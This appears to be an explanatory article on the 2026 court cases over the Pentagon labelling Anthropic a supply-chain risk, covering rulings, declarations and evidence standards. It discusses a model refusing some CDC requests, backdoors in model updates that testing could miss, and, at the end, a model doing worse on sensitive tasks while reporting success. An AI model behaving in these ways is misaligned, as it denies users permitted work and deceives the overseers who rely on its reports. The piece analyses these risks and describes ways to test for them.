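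Judges are also reluctant to overrule the military on national security. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This uncertainty is an operational problem because a commander needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work. But a supplier that openly refuses certain uses poses a different problem from one that secretly damages its product.

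The government also cited three incidents as reasons for distrust:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Nobody identified any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.
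- According to Michael, Anthropic said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to a red line.

The third incident is the best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, but it is weak evidence of covert sabotage because Anthropic asked for a phone call rather than hiding its objection.

### Anthropic's technical answer

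Anthropic replied with written declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. They said that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no access to the model and can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company made the same argument to the Washington court in April, saying there was no "kill switch".

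A deployed model also does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't send it small corrections. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

Anthropic can't alter a model it can't reach, which is a good answer to the fear of interference during an operation. The answer is less complete for a new version of the model. Testing with realistic prompts should expose a model that often refuses military work or does it badly, but it could miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. The government could have raised this weakness with evidence, such as an experiment in which its own tests failed to find a planted backdoor. Lin found that the government had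 offered nothing to counter Anthropic's account of the testing.

### March and April: two early rulings

Lin first ruled on 26 March, when she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the underlying debate as one over whether a private company or the Pentagon should decide what military AI can safely do. She could rule on the punishment without settling that debate. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, Lin found that the measures probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. If the Pentagon was worried, she wrote,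 it "could just stop using Claude".

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. In its *Order* (2026), the court said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that it would not address the merits yet, so the refusal was not a finding that Anthropic was dangerous. The judges compared the harm to each side and decided that Anthropic's probable financial losses mattered less than forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. After the refusal, Axios reports, Anthropic could not take new Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.

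The judges also told both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates, which was the right technical question. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the judges seemed to think that uncertainty about AI might be enough. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model carefully, but every large language model is unpredictable, so this doesn't show that one supplier is more likely than another to commit sabotage.

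### August: what the government conceded

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge can decide claims this way, without a trial, when the two sides don't really dispute the facts that matter. For the claims about the designation, Lin had to decide whether the evidence in the government's record allowed the government to make it.

By then the government had largely abandoned its original argument. On 17 March Michael had said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government then wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". It offered no evidence that Anthropic had such access, and Lin treated this as a concession that the fear was unfounded. She also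 noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The remaining fear was that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin accepted that this was possible in theory, but observed that many suppliers of military software could try to insert something harmful into an update. Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public.

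### Lin's standard of evidence

Lin looked for an "articulable basis" to suspect covert sabotage, meaning a reason that officials can state and a court can examine. She did not require proof that sabotage had occurred. A law about risk would be of little use if the Pentagon had to wait for an attack. Even with the greatest deference to the Pentagon, she found no such basis. The government had not identified any attempt or plan by Anthropic to interfere with operations. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended changes, but it did not claim to have found any.

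She also held that the 2010 law targets "covert acts or hacks", and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. An internal plan to weaken military answers, or an unexplained change in a delivered model, would have come much closer to what the law describes. Her order does not give these examples, but they fit its distinction between covert and open conduct.

The government's behaviour also counted against it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin concluded that people who truly feared a saboteur would not have acted this way. This is persuasive evidence about motive, although a government can want a powerful product and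 still distrust its maker.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered, and Michael had written the risk assessment instead of the intelligence chief. Lin held that the designation was unlawful and arbitrary, that the government had retaliated against protected speech, and that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond. The company could then have corrected the mistake about remote access before the government acted on it.

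Anthropic lost completely on one count, which claimed that Trump violated the separation of powers by giving all agencies an order he had no authority to give. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. Some claims against individual agencies also failed, mostly because those agencies had taken no action or no final action.

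The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

### September: the opposite result

On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology.

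On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". This is the losing side's description, but it identifies the main difference from Lin's approach. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

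The request was still undecided in the latest accounts of the case, from November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Huamani reported in August that the government was expected to fight Lin's final judgment too.

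*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Congress was discussing a defence bill in July that would forbid the Pentagon from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms.

### The legal question and the technical one

The courts decided whether officials had a lawful basis for the designations. An engineer would ask whether Anthropic could sabotage a military model and whether it had done so.

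| Question | Answer from the case |
|---|---|
| Did the Pentagon have a lawful basis to designate Anthropic? | No under the 2010 law, according to Lin; yes under the 2018 law, according to the Washington majority |
| Could Anthropic alter or shut down a model already on Pentagon systems? | Anthropic's staff said no, and the government offered Lin no evidence against this |
| Could Anthropic hide something in a new version? | Possible in theory, as with other suppliers; Lin's order describes no experiment on whether Pentagon tests would find it |
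| Has Anthropic sabotaged a model it supplied to the Pentagon? | The government gave Lin no evidence that it had |

The claim that Anthropic might sabotage a military model ranks as argued only on the four levels of evidence. The September ruling did not move it higher, because the judges were reviewing the secretary's decision and nobody had demonstrated an attack.

Lin's ruling does not show that Claude is secure. She relied on documents and declarations, and accepted Anthropic's technical account largely because the government did not dispute it. That is how summary judgment works, but a security tester would want to check that account by experiment. Lin could also have ruled against the designation because of the missing procedural steps alone, even if the model had contained an undiscovered backdoor.

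The Pentagon could test much of this itself. Comparing the hash of each installed model with that of the version its testers approved would reveal any later change to the file. To look for sabotage that Anthropic had built in, the Pentagon could give Claude pairs of equally difficult tasks, only one of which touches on surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Claude openly refused the sensitive task, that would reflect the dispute the two sides already had. If it accepted both but repeatedly did worse on the sensitive one while reporting success, the Pentagon would have some of the evidence that Lin found missing.
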